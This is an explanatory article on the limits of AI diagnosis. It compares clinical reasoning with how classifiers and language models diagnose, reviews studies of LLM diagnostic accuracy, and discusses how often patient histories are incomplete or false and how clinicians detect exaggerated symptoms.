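# Limits of AI diagnosis when patient histories are unreliable or presentations are novel

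## How does a doctor reach a diagnosis, and how does an AI system?

Diagnosis means finding the condition that explains a patient's complaint. Doctors question and examine the patient, order tests and weigh the possible causes. Computer programs now do parts of this work. Some are classifiers, which sort a case into one of a fixed list of diseases. Others are large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. Developers now use LLMs to read medical records or to question patients directly.

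Both kinds of program face two problems that doctors also face. The description of the patient they start from may be wrong, because patients forget things, leave things out and occasionally make things up. The patient may also have something unlike any case the program has processed.

### One patient with chest pain

Chest pain accounts for about 6% of emergency department visits and is the most common reason for emergency admission to hospital, according to *Utility of the History and Physical Examination* (Dezman, Mattu and Body, 2017). *The logic of medical reasoning* (Pietarinen and Stanley, 2025) presents a case scenario in which a 54-year-old man feels severe chest pain while walking downstairs to breakfast. He rates the pain seven out of ten. When the triage nurse asks how often he has had this type of pain, he says never.

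His answers begin the history, which is what the patient, or someone speaking for the patient, tells the clinician about symptoms, past illness, medicines and circumstances. His symptoms and the signs that staff can observe make up his presentation. The team used it to draw up a differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain it, usually ranked by likelihood or danger. They first considered acute coronary syndrome, a group of conditions, including heart attack, in which the heart muscle suddenly loses blood flow. They gave him morphine, the pain eased, and his blood pressure fell to 100/65. The physician ordered an electrocardiogram (ECG, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity) and blood tests for enzymes released by damaged heart muscle.

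The physical examination then revealed a soft heart murmur, and urgent imaging showed an enlarged aorta, the main artery leaving the heart. The man had an aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of that artery. The team changed his treatment, giving him drugs to bring his heart rate below 60 beats a minute and planning a stent graft. In the scenario, they learned only after the scan that he had a family history of vascular Ehlers-Danlos syndrome, an inherited disorder that weakens arteries. If they had known this when he arrived, they would have ranked dissection much higher among the possible diagnoses.

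Choosing what to ask is therefore part of the reasoning, as *The challenge of cognitive science for medical diagnosis* points out. It also describes a common error called premature closure, in which the clinician settles on a diagnosis before gathering enough information to rule out the others.

### Recognising and testing

The earliest psychological account of diagnosis treated it as hypothesis testing. In this account, as described in *Clinical problem solving and diagnostic decision making* (Elstein and Schwarz, 2002), the doctor forms a few possible explanations early, works out what else should be present if each were true, and looks for those findings. A doctor who suspects a heart attack, for example, expects certain ECG changes and raised enzymes, and so orders both tests.

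Hypothesis testing does not explain why some doctors diagnose better than others, because successful and unsuccessful diagnosticians both do it. Knowledge of the particular field matters more, and experts on familiar ground often recognise a case without explicitly testing any hypotheses. Elstein and Schwarz conclude that doctors use recognition for easy cases and deliberate testing for hard ones. Doctors differ in which cases they find easy.

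According to one theory, the expert recognises an illness script, a remembered picture of a disease. *Using script theory to cultivate illness script formation and clinical reasoning* (Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues, 2015) describes three kinds of content in a script: the conditions that make the disease likely, the fault in the body, and the symptoms and signs that follow. In the paper's example, a young woman clutches the left side of her head and reports a headache that started slowly. Within moments the physician's migraine script comes to mind, and the physician expects throbbing pain and sensitivity to light. If her answers fit, the physician reaches the diagnosis quickly. But if she turns out to have a fever, a script for brain abscess also comes to mind, and the physician switches to slower reasoning.

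Scripts also let a physician fill in missing information. Lubarsky and colleagues write that once enough features match, the physician may assume the rest are present without checking. This saves time when the patient's account is accurate and the disease presents typically. Otherwise, the features the physician filled in from memory may be wrong.

Their essay is theoretical, and the experimental evidence is less clear-cut than the migraine example. Elstein and Schwarz report support for two competing accounts of what doctors store in memory. The first is that they store memories of individual patients, which would explain why the location of a rash influences the diagnosis even when it should not. The second is that they store abstract prototypes, which would explain why experts are better at naming the findings that would complete a clinical picture. For cardiology, Brush, Sherbino and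 Norman (2022), in *Diagnostic reasoning in cardiovascular medicine*, favour remembered examples as the source of the first quick list of diagnoses, which doctors then test. *Thirty years of illness scripts* (Custers, 2015) traces the script idea's entry into medicine to early attempts to build diagnostic systems in artificial intelligence.

### Weighing a finding

Recognition proposes diseases. How far a finding should then shift the doctor's belief is a question with an exact answer, Bayes' rule. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not:

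posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the estimated odds of the disease before the finding, and the posterior odds are the estimate after it. The likelihood ratio is how many times as often the finding occurs in people with the disease as in people without it.

Suppose 10% of patients like this one have the disease, so the prior odds are 1 to 9. A finding with a likelihood ratio of 9 raises the odds to 9 to 9, which is a probability of 50%. Counting patients gives the same result. If the finding occurs in 90% of patients with the disease and 10% of those without it, then among 100 patients it appears in 9 of the 10 who have the disease and 9 of the 90 who don't. Half of the 18 patients with the finding have the disease.

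*Diagnostic values of chest pain history, ECG, troponin and clinical gestalt* gives ratios for acute coronary syndrome, measured in emergency patients. Troponin is a protein that injured heart muscle releases into the blood. The last column applies each ratio separately to a prior of 10%, chosen here for illustration.

| Finding | Likelihood ratio | Probability after the finding |
|---|---|---|
| History typical of acute coronary syndrome | 4.3 | 32% |
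| History not suspicious | 0.02 | 0.2% |
| ECG shows reduced blood flow | 7.6 | 46% |
| ECG shows no such change | 0.6 | 6% |
| Troponin raised | 24.9 | 73% |
| Troponin not raised | 0.7 | 7% |

Multiplying the ratios together as results come in works only when the findings are independent of one another, both among people with the disease and among people without it. These findings are not independent. A history typical of heart attack had a ratio of 4.9 across all the patients, but only 1.6 after the researchers excluded those with an abnormal ECG and raised troponin. Each ratio also applies to the finding itself, so a patient's report of the finding is weaker evidence if the report may be false.

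Elstein and Schwarz think that probably only a minority of doctors use Bayes' rule in daily practice. They list the ways informal judgement departs from it: doctors adjust their starting estimate too little, give more weight to what they hear last, and discount negative findings. Elstein and Schwarz add that nobody has established how common these errors are, and that expert reasoning is very likely right in most cases.

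### How much rests on the history

In the table, a normal ECG or first troponin barely lowers the probability of the disease, while an unsuspicious history almost rules it out. Doctors act on this difference. *What decides the suspicion of acute coronary syndrome* (Kamali, Söderholm and Ekelund, 2014) found that in 1,151 consecutive emergency patients with chest pain, symptoms determined whether the physician suspected the syndrome at all.

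*Relative Contributions of History-taking, Physical Examination, and Laboratory Investigation to Diagnosis* (Hampton, Harrison and colleagues, 1975) reports the classic measurement of these contributions, made in a British outpatient clinic. Physicians wrote down their diagnosis after reading the referral letter and taking the history, and again after the examination. They could name up to three possibilities and divided ten points of confidence among them, with "don't know" as a further option. The sample form gives six points to angina and four to hiatus hernia, a stomach problem that can also cause chest pain. Two months later the researchers compared these entries with the diagnosis in the patient's file.

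In 66 of 80 patients, the diagnosis the physician made from the referral letter and history agreed with the final one. The examination was needed to reach the final diagnosis in six or seven patients (the paper gives both figures), and laboratory tests were needed in seven. The physician could make almost nothing of the history in eight patients, and examination and tests usually did not make up for this. Examination led to a diagnosis in two of the eight and tests in one, while the other five still had no definite organic cause at the final review.

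These patients were non-urgent referrals from general practitioners, and Hampton and colleagues warn against extending the result to other settings. Later figures vary widely. Sandler (1979), in *Costs of unnecessary tests*, credited the history with 56% of diagnoses in 630 outpatients. *A study on relative contributions of the history, physical examination and investigations* (2000) found a share of about 79% among 98 patients who received a diagnosis. The share may be much lower for chest symptoms. *Effect of Supervised Students' Involvement on Diagnostic Accuracy in Hospitalized Medical Patients* cites work by Leuppi and colleagues in which the diagnosis after the history was correct in only 41% of 243 such patients.

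Another limit of Hampton's study is that it measured agreement between an early diagnosis and a later one from the same clinic. If a patient gave a false account and nobody found out, the two diagnoses would agree and the case would count as a correct diagnosis from the history. The study therefore shows how heavily doctors rely on what patients tell them, but not how often they are right to do so.

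### Inference to the best explanation

Philosophers call this kind of reasoning abduction. In its modern textbook form, abduction means considering a set of candidate explanations for some evidence and inferring that the best one is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) gives medical diagnosis as a standard example. The American logician Charles Peirce had earlier used the word for the step before that, thinking of the candidates. Pietarinen and Stanley follow Peirce's usage, in which abduction proposes a hypothesis, deduction works out what should follow from it, and induction checks the prediction against results.

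New evidence can overturn an abductive conclusion even if all the old evidence remains true. The man's chest pain was still real after the scan, but a coronary cause was no longer the best explanation of everything the team knew.

The textbook rule also makes two assumptions that matching symptoms to diseases cannot establish. The first is that the evidence is true. Several philosophers argue that trusting testimony is itself a small abduction, because the best explanation of why someone says something is normally that they have good reason to believe it and want the listener to believe it too. In a clinic, the better explanation is sometimes that the patient is confused, embarrassed or seeking a prescription. A doctor who asks why this patient is giving this account is judging whether the account is true.

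The rule also works only if the right answer is among the candidates. If it is not, the method selects what the philosopher Bas van Fraassen called "the best of a bad lot". So the doctor must also judge whether any known disease fits the case well enough. A ranking cannot show this, because something always comes first.

### How the programs produce an answer

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (Toma and Yusupov, 2026) describes how a classifier learns from examples that people have already labelled. The simplest kind multiplies each input, such as age or blood pressure, by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability. Deep neural networks replace the single sum with many layers of calculation. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the errors on the labelled examples.

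The list of labels is fixed before training starts. Suppose a chest pain classifier has three labels, which are coronary syndrome, pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung) and acid reflux. For a new patient it computes the scores 2, 1 and 0. A common final step raises the number e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives 67%, 24% and 9%. These percentages always add up to 100%, so the man with the torn aorta would also get three percentages, all for diseases he did not have. Some classifiers score each label separately and can return low values for every label, but they cannot output a disease outside the list, and they have a "none of these" option only if the developers build one.

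A classifier works well as a test. Toma and Yusupov describe a pneumonia detector that flags 95% of X-rays with pneumonia and wrongly flags 10% of those without. Dividing 95 by 10 gives a likelihood ratio of 9.5, so a positive result raises a 10% prior probability of pneumonia to about 51%. Someone still has to supply the prior and decide that pneumonia is the right thing to look for.

An LLM uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. Given a written case and a request for a differential diagnosis, it produces the list in this way. Further training steers it towards answers that human raters prefer or that pass automatic checks, and many recent models write out pages of working before they answer. Because an LLM isn't limited to a fixed list of diseases, it can name any disease that its training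 text described, including aortic dissection. But nothing in the procedure requires it to set a prior or multiply by a likelihood ratio, and the order of its list can't be assumed to reflect the diseases' probabilities unless someone has checked it against outcomes. The selection of each word usually involves some chance, so the same case can yield different lists on different runs, whereas a trained classifier returns the same output for the same input.

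Pietarinen and Stanley say this does not amount to abduction, because machines reduce error but do not make genuine abductions. Pierotti and Cremaschi (2026), in *Toward an epistemic grounding of clinical reasoning*, are more careful. They accept that an AI-generated disproof of a conjecture in geometry shows a form of abduction, but doubt that it settles the matter for clinical work. They say their view would be weakened by systems that form and revise explanations of individual patients as well as clinicians do, from the interaction alone. Their subject is psychological diagnosis, where the argument for human involvement is strongest. For chest pain, whether the program's reasoning is called abduction matters less than whether it makes the two judgements that the textbook rule leaves out, which experiments can test.

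### Choosing the next question, and what never arrives

A program that talks to patients must also decide what to ask. One approach is to keep a probability for each disease and pick the question whose answer should reduce uncertainty most, assuming the patient answers accurately. If two diseases are each 50% likely, and a symptom occurs in 90% of patients with the first and 10% of patients with the second, a yes makes the first disease 90% likely and a no makes the second 90% likely. The program would ask about that symptom rather than one equally common in both diseases, which would leave the probabilities unchanged.

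An LLM in conversation usually doesn't make this calculation. It generates its next question as a likely continuation of the interview, given its training and the developers' instructions. Some developers add software that has the model keep a running differential and note missing information before it writes the next question. In both designs, the patient's reply becomes part of the text the model uses to generate everything that follows.

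Pierotti and Cremaschi observe that AI systems process representations of the clinical encounter. They also acknowledge that human supervisors do the same when they advise on patients they have never met. A second-hand description can therefore support useful reasoning, but it limits the information available.

| | Receives | Does not receive |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor at the bedside | The patient's words and manner, the body, test results, relatives, records | What nobody mentions, shows or tests for |
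| Image classifier | One image or a set of images | The complaint and the history, unless developers add them as inputs |
| Classifier using record data | Fixed fields that staff or machines fill in | Anything for which there is no field |
| LLM reading a record | The text that staff chose to write | What the patient said and staff left out |
| LLM questioning a patient by text | The patient's typed answers | Face, voice and gait, and any physical examination |

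Systems that accept speech or video narrow the last gap, but they cannot examine a patient by touch, such as by pressing on the abdomen. A text-based system could have learned about the sudden pain felt by the man on the stairs and, if it had asked, about the disorder in his family. It could have learned about the murmur only after a doctor had listened to his chest and written down the finding.

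## How well does AI diagnose when the information is sound?

When clinicians have already written up a case, a good LLM can name the right disease about as often as an experienced doctor, and in some studies more often. But in another study, 21 models often failed more than 80% of the questions about differential diagnosis. Much of the difference between these results comes from how the researchers set and scored the task.

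### Emergency patients at three stages

The strongest evidence comes from *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, 2026), which used the records of 76 emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a teaching hospital in Boston. OpenAI's o1, an LLM that works through a problem at length before answering, and two senior physicians in internal medicine read the same text. Each gave a differential diagnosis of up to five conditions for three points in the patient's care: when a nurse first assessed them (triage), after an emergency doctor had seen them, and when the hospital admitted them to a ward or intensive care.

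Two other physicians scored the lists from 0 to 5 without knowing who had written them. A list earned 5 if it contained the exact diagnosis and 4 if it contained something very close. The table gives the share of lists that scored 4 or 5 and the number of patients this represents.

| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% (51) | 55.3% (42) | 50.0% (38) |
| Seen by emergency doctor | 72.4% (55) | 61.8% (47) | 52.6% (40) |
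| Admission | 81.6% (62) | 78.9% (60) | 69.7% (53) |

o1's lead was largest at triage, when the record held the least information. By admission it was only two patients ahead of the better physician, and the researchers found significant differences only at the first two stages. Scoring the lists took some judgement, and the two raters gave the same score only 54% of the time. Bias for or against the machine is unlikely to explain the result, though. When the raters guessed whether a human or an AI had written each list, one answered "can't tell" for 84% of them and the other for 94%.

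The study covers one hospital, and the two physicians worked only from notes. Brodeur and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept, because emergency doctors often have to decide how urgent a case is and what to do immediately, which is a different task from naming the disease. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield points out that the paper does not analyse which patients the model misdiagnosed. The model's errors could be concentrated among older people or those with unusual presentations, and the averages would not show it.

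### Published cases and probabilities

The same researchers gave an earlier version of the model, o1-preview, 143 case conferences from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which are hard cases that developers have used to test diagnostic programs since the 1950s. The model's list of possible diagnoses included the correct one in 78.3% of the cases, and its first choice was correct in 52%. Accuracy did not differ significantly between cases published before and after the model's training data ended. For 136 of the cases, the researchers also asked the model which tests to order next. Two physicians judged its answer correct in 87.5%, helpful in another 11% and unhelpful in 1.5%.

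o1-preview did not show a clear advantage on every task. For 18 teaching cases, the researchers counted how many of the dangerous conditions that a doctor must not miss appeared in the first list of possible diagnoses. o1-preview included a median of 92% of them, not significantly more than doctors or the older GPT-4. On six unpublished cases, its median score was 97%, against 74% for physicians using their usual reference sources, but with so few cases, the plausible range for the difference ran from just below zero to 41 percentage points.

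Another experiment used five primary care cases to test how well o1-preview could estimate the probability of a disease before a test and after a positive or negative result. An expert panel had derived the reference answers from published figures, and 553 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants had already answered the same questions. o1-preview did slightly better than GPT-4 overall, and the clinicians' estimates varied much more widely than either model's. In the case about reduced blood flow to the heart, o1-preview was substantially more accurate than GPT-4 and the clinicians once the test result was known. An LLM's estimates can therefore come close to those given by Bayes' rule.

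### When the AI takes the history

In all of these experiments the researchers supplied the facts. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that had to collect them by interviewing patients by text, Google's LLM-based AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer). From April to November 2025, 100 patients at a primary care clinic of the same Boston hospital exchanged messages with it before an urgent care appointment.

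Each conversation took place up to five days before the visit. While asking questions, AMIE kept a summary of the patient, a working differential and a list of missing information. It then told the patient how it understood the case, invited corrections and presented possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. A physician watched every conversation by screen sharing and could stop it if the patient seemed at risk. None had to, although one corrected AMIE for saying that a past operation was still to come.

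Two patients missed their appointments, which left 98 for analysis. Eight weeks after each visit, three physicians reviewed the patient's chart and decided on the final diagnosis without seeing AMIE's output. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, ranked it in the top three in 75% and ranked it first in 56%. Other physicians then compared AMIE's lists and treatment plans with those of the clinic's clinicians, without being told which was which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the lists, but rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and more cost-effective.

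That comparison is hard to interpret because the raters were often comparing AMIE with clinicians who had already read its suggestions. The clinic's doctors and nurse practitioners were sent AMIE's transcript, summary and list of diagnoses before they saw the patient. In surveys covering 60 visits, they said they had not had a chance to read the material for 16. In 57% of the other 44, they thought the material had definitely or probably changed what they did.

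The 90% figure may have a similar weakness. The physicians who decided the final diagnosis did not see AMIE's list, but they worked from charts written by clinicians who may have seen it. In 52 of the 98 patients, no test had confirmed the diagnosis. If a clinician accepted AMIE's suggestion in one of these cases, that suggestion could have become the answer AMIE was scored against. AMIE's accuracy tended to be higher in this group than in the 46 patients with a confirming test, though this may also be because minor complaints are easier to diagnose.

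The patients were a selected group. Clinic staff had already decided that none of them needed emergency care. Every participant had a single main complaint, was an established patient of the clinic, had English listed as their primary language and could use a laptop or desktop computer. The researchers excluded patients with a known pregnancy or a mental health complaint. The clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent care visits during the study, and 140 eligible patients agreed by phone to take part.

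Every participant talked to AMIE, so the study cannot show whether the conversation improved anyone's care. Researchers have since announced a nationwide randomised study, which could test this by comparing patients who use such a system with those who do not.

### Why one study found failure rates above 80%

Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) reached a much less favourable conclusion in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*. They tested 21 LLMs, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4, on 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. They revealed each case in steps and asked about the differential diagnosis, the tests to order, the final diagnosis and the treatment. Failure rates on the differential diagnosis questions often exceeded 80%. The models were more than 90% accurate on the final diagnosis when they had the full case,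 according to the trade magazine 24x7.

The two studies defined success differently. In the emergency study, a list of five diagnoses counted as a success if at least one was right or very close, even if the other four were wrong. Rao and colleagues used select-all-that-apply questions. The models replied in free text, and a medical student matched each reply to the options. A reply earned full credit only if it included every correct option and no incorrect one.

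Under this rule, a model with fairly good judgement can still have a high failure rate. Suppose a question has ten options and a model judges each one correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others. Its chance of getting all ten right is 0.85^10, or about 20%. It would fail about 80% of such questions, even though it would typically make only one or two mistakes on each.

The paper also contains a more lenient measure. Rao and colleagues combine a model's accuracy on five kinds of question into one score by plotting the five values on the spokes of a pentagon, joining the points and dividing the enclosed area by the area of the full pentagon. If the accuracies, going round the pentagon, are *a* to *e*, the score is:

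(*ab* + *bc* + *cd* + *de* + *ea*) ÷ 5

A model with 20% accuracy on differential diagnosis and perfect accuracy on everything else would score (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.2 + 0.2) ÷ 5 = 0.68. But the models built for step-by-step reasoning averaged 0.76, which requires an average accuracy of at least 40% on differential diagnosis. So either these models failed at differential diagnosis less than 80% of the time, or the score gives partial credit that the failure rate does not.

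Two other differences make the study's result hard to compare with the one in *Science*. Rao and colleagues left the models' optional reasoning settings off, whereas o1 always reasons before it answers. They also had no doctors answer the same questions. The physicians in the emergency study missed the diagnosis in about half of the patients at triage, even though they were judged by a much easier rule, so they might have failed many of these questions too.

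Rao and colleagues conclude that LLMs settle too early on a single answer, while clinicians keep several possibilities open. The failure rate alone cannot show this, because a model fails if it lists either too few diagnoses or too many.

### Long lists and unstated diagnoses

A larger study, *EarlyDx* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), found that models list too many diagnoses. It used 154,834 emergency visits that ended in hospital admission. The data came from MIMIC-IV, a research database of patient records from Beth Israel Deaconess, the same hospital as in the two Boston studies above. Each model received the information recorded by the time of admission and wrote its own list of diagnoses.

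The researchers compared these lists with the diagnoses billed for the emergency visit. Some billed diagnoses depended on later results, so an LLM first checked each diagnosis against the record. The main analysis used only those supported by a specific finding, about a third of the total. Recall is the share of these diagnoses that a list included, and precision is the share of a list's entries that matched one of them. The researchers also measured both for six dangerous conditions, including heart attack, stroke and sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

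| | Recall, supported diagnoses | Precision, supported diagnoses | Recall, dangerous conditions | Precision, dangerous conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 83% | 17% | 85% | 25–28% |
| GPT-5.5 | 77% | 27% | 75% | 25–28% |
| Small model trained on these records | 54% | 48% | 54% | 78% |
| Clinician reading the same text | 68% | 20% | 78% | 44% |

The scoring partly explains the low precision. Billing records usually leave out conditions that doctors considered and then ruled out. For the man with the torn aorta, coronary syndrome was a reasonable first suspicion, but it would count as an error. The scoring also penalized the clinician, who listed 2.6 diagnoses per visit, compared with about 1.4 in the billing record.

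The clinician was more selective than the general models in flagging dangerous conditions. GPT-5.5 found almost as many of these conditions as the clinician but raised many more false alarms. Claude Opus 4.8 warned of at least one dangerous condition in 46 of 200 visits, while the records listed one in only 14. Li and colleagues treat these comparisons as indicative because they are based on one clinician and partly on samples of the visits.

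They also asked how much of the models' success came from copying. In 43% of the supported diagnoses, the name or all its main words already appeared in the text. General LLMs used without extra training found 37% to 65% of the diagnoses named in the text, but only 9% to 31% of the others. The clinician found 45% of the named diagnoses and 48% of the others.

The paper's figures are inconsistent. The main results report that Claude Opus 4.8 found 83% of diagnoses overall, which is impossible if it found at most 65% of the named diagnoses and 31% of the others. The clinician's figures have the same problem. Either the two analyses counted matches differently or one contains an error. The gap between named and unnamed diagnoses is plausible, but its size is uncertain until the discrepancy is explained.

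### Changing an opinion when new facts arrive

Doctors rarely get all the information about a case at once, so they also need to judge how much each new finding should change their minds. Medical schools assess this skill with script concordance tests. Each question describes a patient, suggests a diagnosis and adds a new finding. The test-taker says whether the finding makes the diagnosis more or less likely, and by how much.

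These questions have no single correct answer, so examiners compare each response with those of a panel of experienced clinicians. Usually, the panel's most popular answer earns full credit, and other answers earn credit in proportion to how many panelists chose them. If six of ten panelists choose "slightly less likely" and three choose "no change", the first answer earns one point and the second earns half a point.

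In *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, McCoy and colleagues assembled 750 such questions. They came from ten international datasets, nine of them newly released, covering several specialties, according to PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* Pittman's *Teaching AI to Think Like a Clinician* reports that the models did better than medical students but worse than residents (doctors in specialist training) and senior physicians. AusDoc's *AI can’t beat doctors at this clinical reasoning test* attributes the shortfall to overconfidence. McCoy told ICT&health, in *Study: AI falls short in clinical reasoning despite exam success*, that the models give too much weight to trivial details and fail to change their conclusions when the patient's information changes.

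A normal ECG in a patient with chest pain barely lowers the probability of coronary syndrome. A model that called the diagnosis "much less likely" on that basis would be overconfident, and a sensible panel would give that answer little credit.

This result seems to conflict with the probability experiment in the *Science* paper, in which o1-preview did at least as well as clinicians. But the probability questions had reference answers based on published data, whereas script concordance answers are scored by their agreement with experts' answers. Doctors' informal estimates are known to depart from Bayes' rule, so a model could lose marks for an answer that was closer to the data than the panel's. The probability experiment also had only five cases. The models in both studies are now old, so neither result shows how current ones would do.

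### What clinicians have already done to a chart

Every system described here except AMIE worked from text that a clinician had prepared. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the *Science* paper, lists what the emergency records contained at each stage. At triage, they contained the patient's age, sex, main complaint and vital signs, the nurse's note and a presumptive diagnosis. The emergency doctor then added a history, examination findings, test results and an explanation of their decisions. By admission, the ward team had added its own assessment and plan.

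Even at triage, o1 was working from a record in which a nurse had chosen what to write down, and which had a field for the suspected cause. At the later stages, the text already included a diagnostic opinion, so some of o1's improvement from 67% to 82% reflects the work that doctors did between stages. The two physicians had the same help, so comparing them with o1 is fair, but the comparison only covers diagnosing from the record of a case that someone else had investigated.

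Part of that investigation leaves no trace in the chart. Suppose a patient says he takes no medicines, but the doctor doubts him, phones his pharmacy and learns that he collects a blood thinner every month. The doctor may then write only that he takes a blood thinner. A model that correctly suggests internal bleeding from that note has reasoned well, but the doctor had already corrected the patient's false statement. If the doctor had believed the patient, the note would contain "no regular medicines", written just like the true statements around it. o1 and the two physicians would have read the same false statement, and none of them could have questioned the patient.

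Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that several existing tests, including some of their own, rely on clinicians to select and tidy the cases, and so may overstate how well models would do with messier data. Li and colleagues note that a patient's record leaves out much of what staff saw, such as how hard the patient was breathing.

In the AMIE study, patients answered the model directly, which exposed some errors in the clinic's records. Two people had to leave the study when their conversations turned to pregnancy and mental health, because their charts listed a different reason for the visit. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues measured safety, satisfaction, conversation quality and diagnostic accuracy, but not whether the patients' answers were true. Clinicians still had to check the answers, and several said in interviews that AMIE's summaries let them spend less of the visit gathering information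 and more of it verifying it. As a safeguard, AMIE repeated the history and asked the patient to correct it. That can catch a misunderstanding, but a patient who gave a false answer on purpose can confirm it.

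## How often are patient histories wrong, and how do clinicians find out?

Most people have at some time kept something relevant from a clinician, although the surveys don't measure how often this happens at an ordinary appointment. Estimates of deliberate feigning range from about 5% of patients in ordinary clinics to more than half of the people examined in some legal settings. Clinicians can rarely spot a false account by watching the person giving it. They do better when they check it against other evidence, such as a pharmacy record or a blood test.

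### Honest errors, withholding, exaggeration and fabrication

Many inaccurate histories are honest mistakes. A man with chest pain may say it began last night when it began an hour ago, which matters because troponin takes hours to rise. A patient who thinks "heart trouble" means a heart attack may deny having any, despite years of treatment for an irregular heartbeat. A daughter who interprets for her mother may reduce a long answer to "no". A patient with delirium, sudden confusion that an infection can cause, may describe a visitor who never came.

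Other patients know, or partly know, that their account is incomplete or untrue.

| | Example | Usual motives |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding | A man with chest pain doesn't mention that he took sildenafil, an erection drug, last night. Nitrates, a common treatment for heart pain, could now lower his blood pressure dangerously. | Embarrassment, fear of a lecture, or a belief that it doesn't matter |
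| Exaggeration | A woman whose back pain is usually four out of ten says that it is always ten. | Wanting to be believed, to be seen sooner or to qualify for a benefit |
| Fabrication | A man with no pain describes a kidney stone to get an opioid. | Drugs, money, time off work, or medical care for its own sake |

Doctors divide fabrication by motive. Malingering is feigning or exaggerating illness for an outside gain, such as money or time off work. In factitious disorder, the patient feigns or induces illness without an obvious outside reward. Suppose a patient injects insulin he doesn't need and arrives at hospital with dangerously low blood sugar. He is malingering if he wants to delay his trial, but has factitious disorder if he wants only to be admitted and looked after. In both cases, the low blood sugar is real but the history is false.

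*Practical pathway for the management of depression in the workplace* distinguishes both from somatic symptom disorder, in which a patient worries excessively about symptoms and seeks a lot of care for them but does not deceive anyone.

### How many patients withhold information

The best-known figures come from *Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information* (Levy, Scherer and colleagues, 2018). In 2015, the researchers asked 4,510 US adults in two online surveys whether they had ever avoided telling a clinician any of seven things. One group came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay (average age 36), and the other was made up of people aged 50 or over (average age 61).

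| Ever avoided telling a clinician that they... | Younger group | Older group |
|---|---|---|
| disagreed with a recommendation | 46% | 31% |
| did not understand instructions | 32% | 24% |
| had an unhealthy diet | 25% | 20% |
| did not take a prescribed medicine as instructed | 23% | 18% |
| did not exercise | 22% | 22% |
| took a certain medicine | 15% | 10% |
| took someone else's prescription medicine | 14% | 9% |
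| Any of the seven | 81% | 61% |

The two most common items are about what the clinician said, and a patient who disagrees with advice without saying so may still have given an accurate history. The three items about medicines matter more for diagnosis because drugs can cause symptoms and alter test results.

These are also lifetime figures. Suppose a person withholds something at 3% of appointments, each independent of the others. After 50 appointments, the chance that they have done so at least once is 1 − 0.97^50, or about 78%. A result like 81% could therefore come from people who were open at nearly every visit. In *MedDialBench*, a test of how AI models cope with uncooperative simulated patients, Luo, Jiang and Wu (2026) quote the range of 60% to 81% without mentioning that it covers a lifetime.

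Levy and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how often respondents withheld information. They expect respondents underreported it, since people who hide things from doctors may also hide them from surveys. Imperfect memory could also have lowered the figures. Fewer people in the older group reported withholding something, even though they had many more years in which to do so, but the researchers also recruited the groups differently.

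Patients most often withheld information because they feared being judged or lectured. The younger group gave this reason for 82% of the things they had withheld, and the older group for 64%. The younger group thought 39% of the things they withheld didn't matter, and the older group thought the same of 33%. Patients who withhold something for that reason may well disclose it if asked directly. A review cited by Levy and colleagues found that 20% to 77% of cancer patients, depending on the study, had not told clinicians about complementary treatments, and a common reason was that the clinician had not asked.

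*Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats* (Levy, Scherer and colleagues, 2019) reports results from the same surveys on more dangerous secrets. Of the people who had experienced depression, suicidal thoughts, abuse or sexual assault, 47.5% of the younger group and 40% of the older group had hidden at least one of these from a clinician. In both groups, about 42% of those who had suffered abuse had concealed it. More than half the time, respondents said one reason was that they didn't want the information in their medical record, compared with about a third of the time for the everyday items. If a woman hides abuse by saying she broke her wrist in a fall, a doctor who believes her may treat the fracture correctly and send her home to the person who caused it.

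### Tests for exaggerated symptoms

Psychologists have developed two kinds of test for accounts that seem implausible. A symptom validity test is a questionnaire that includes rare or non-existent symptoms, such as headaches so severe that the feet hurt. Patients who report many of these are probably over-reporting their real symptoms too. A performance validity test looks like a hard memory test but is easy enough that most people with brain injuries pass.

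Some performance tests offer two choices per question. On a test with 50 questions, a patient who remembered nothing would get about 25 right by guessing, and would score 15 or lower only about once in 300 attempts. A patient who scores that low almost certainly recognised some right answers and avoided them.

Few people score below chance, so test developers set the pass mark well above it and accept some errors. *Performance Validity Test Failure in the Clinical Population* (Roor, Peters and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier analysis in which well-researched performance tests detected 69% of people who were underperforming and wrongly failed 10% of those who were not. A failed test therefore has a likelihood ratio of 6.9 for underperformance. This is useful evidence about a patient's effort on a memory task, but a patient can fail one of these tests after giving an accurate history.

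A failed test doesn't show that a patient meant to deceive. *When Patients Overreport Symptoms* (2019), a review by Merckelbach and colleagues, describes several causes of over-reporting besides malingering. Earlier questionnaires can make people more likely to say yes to questions about symptoms, misinformation can make their symptoms seem worse, some people answer without paying attention, and some personality traits make over-reporting more likely. For example, people with alexithymia have difficulty identifying their own feelings and may mistake ordinary tiredness for a sign of disease.

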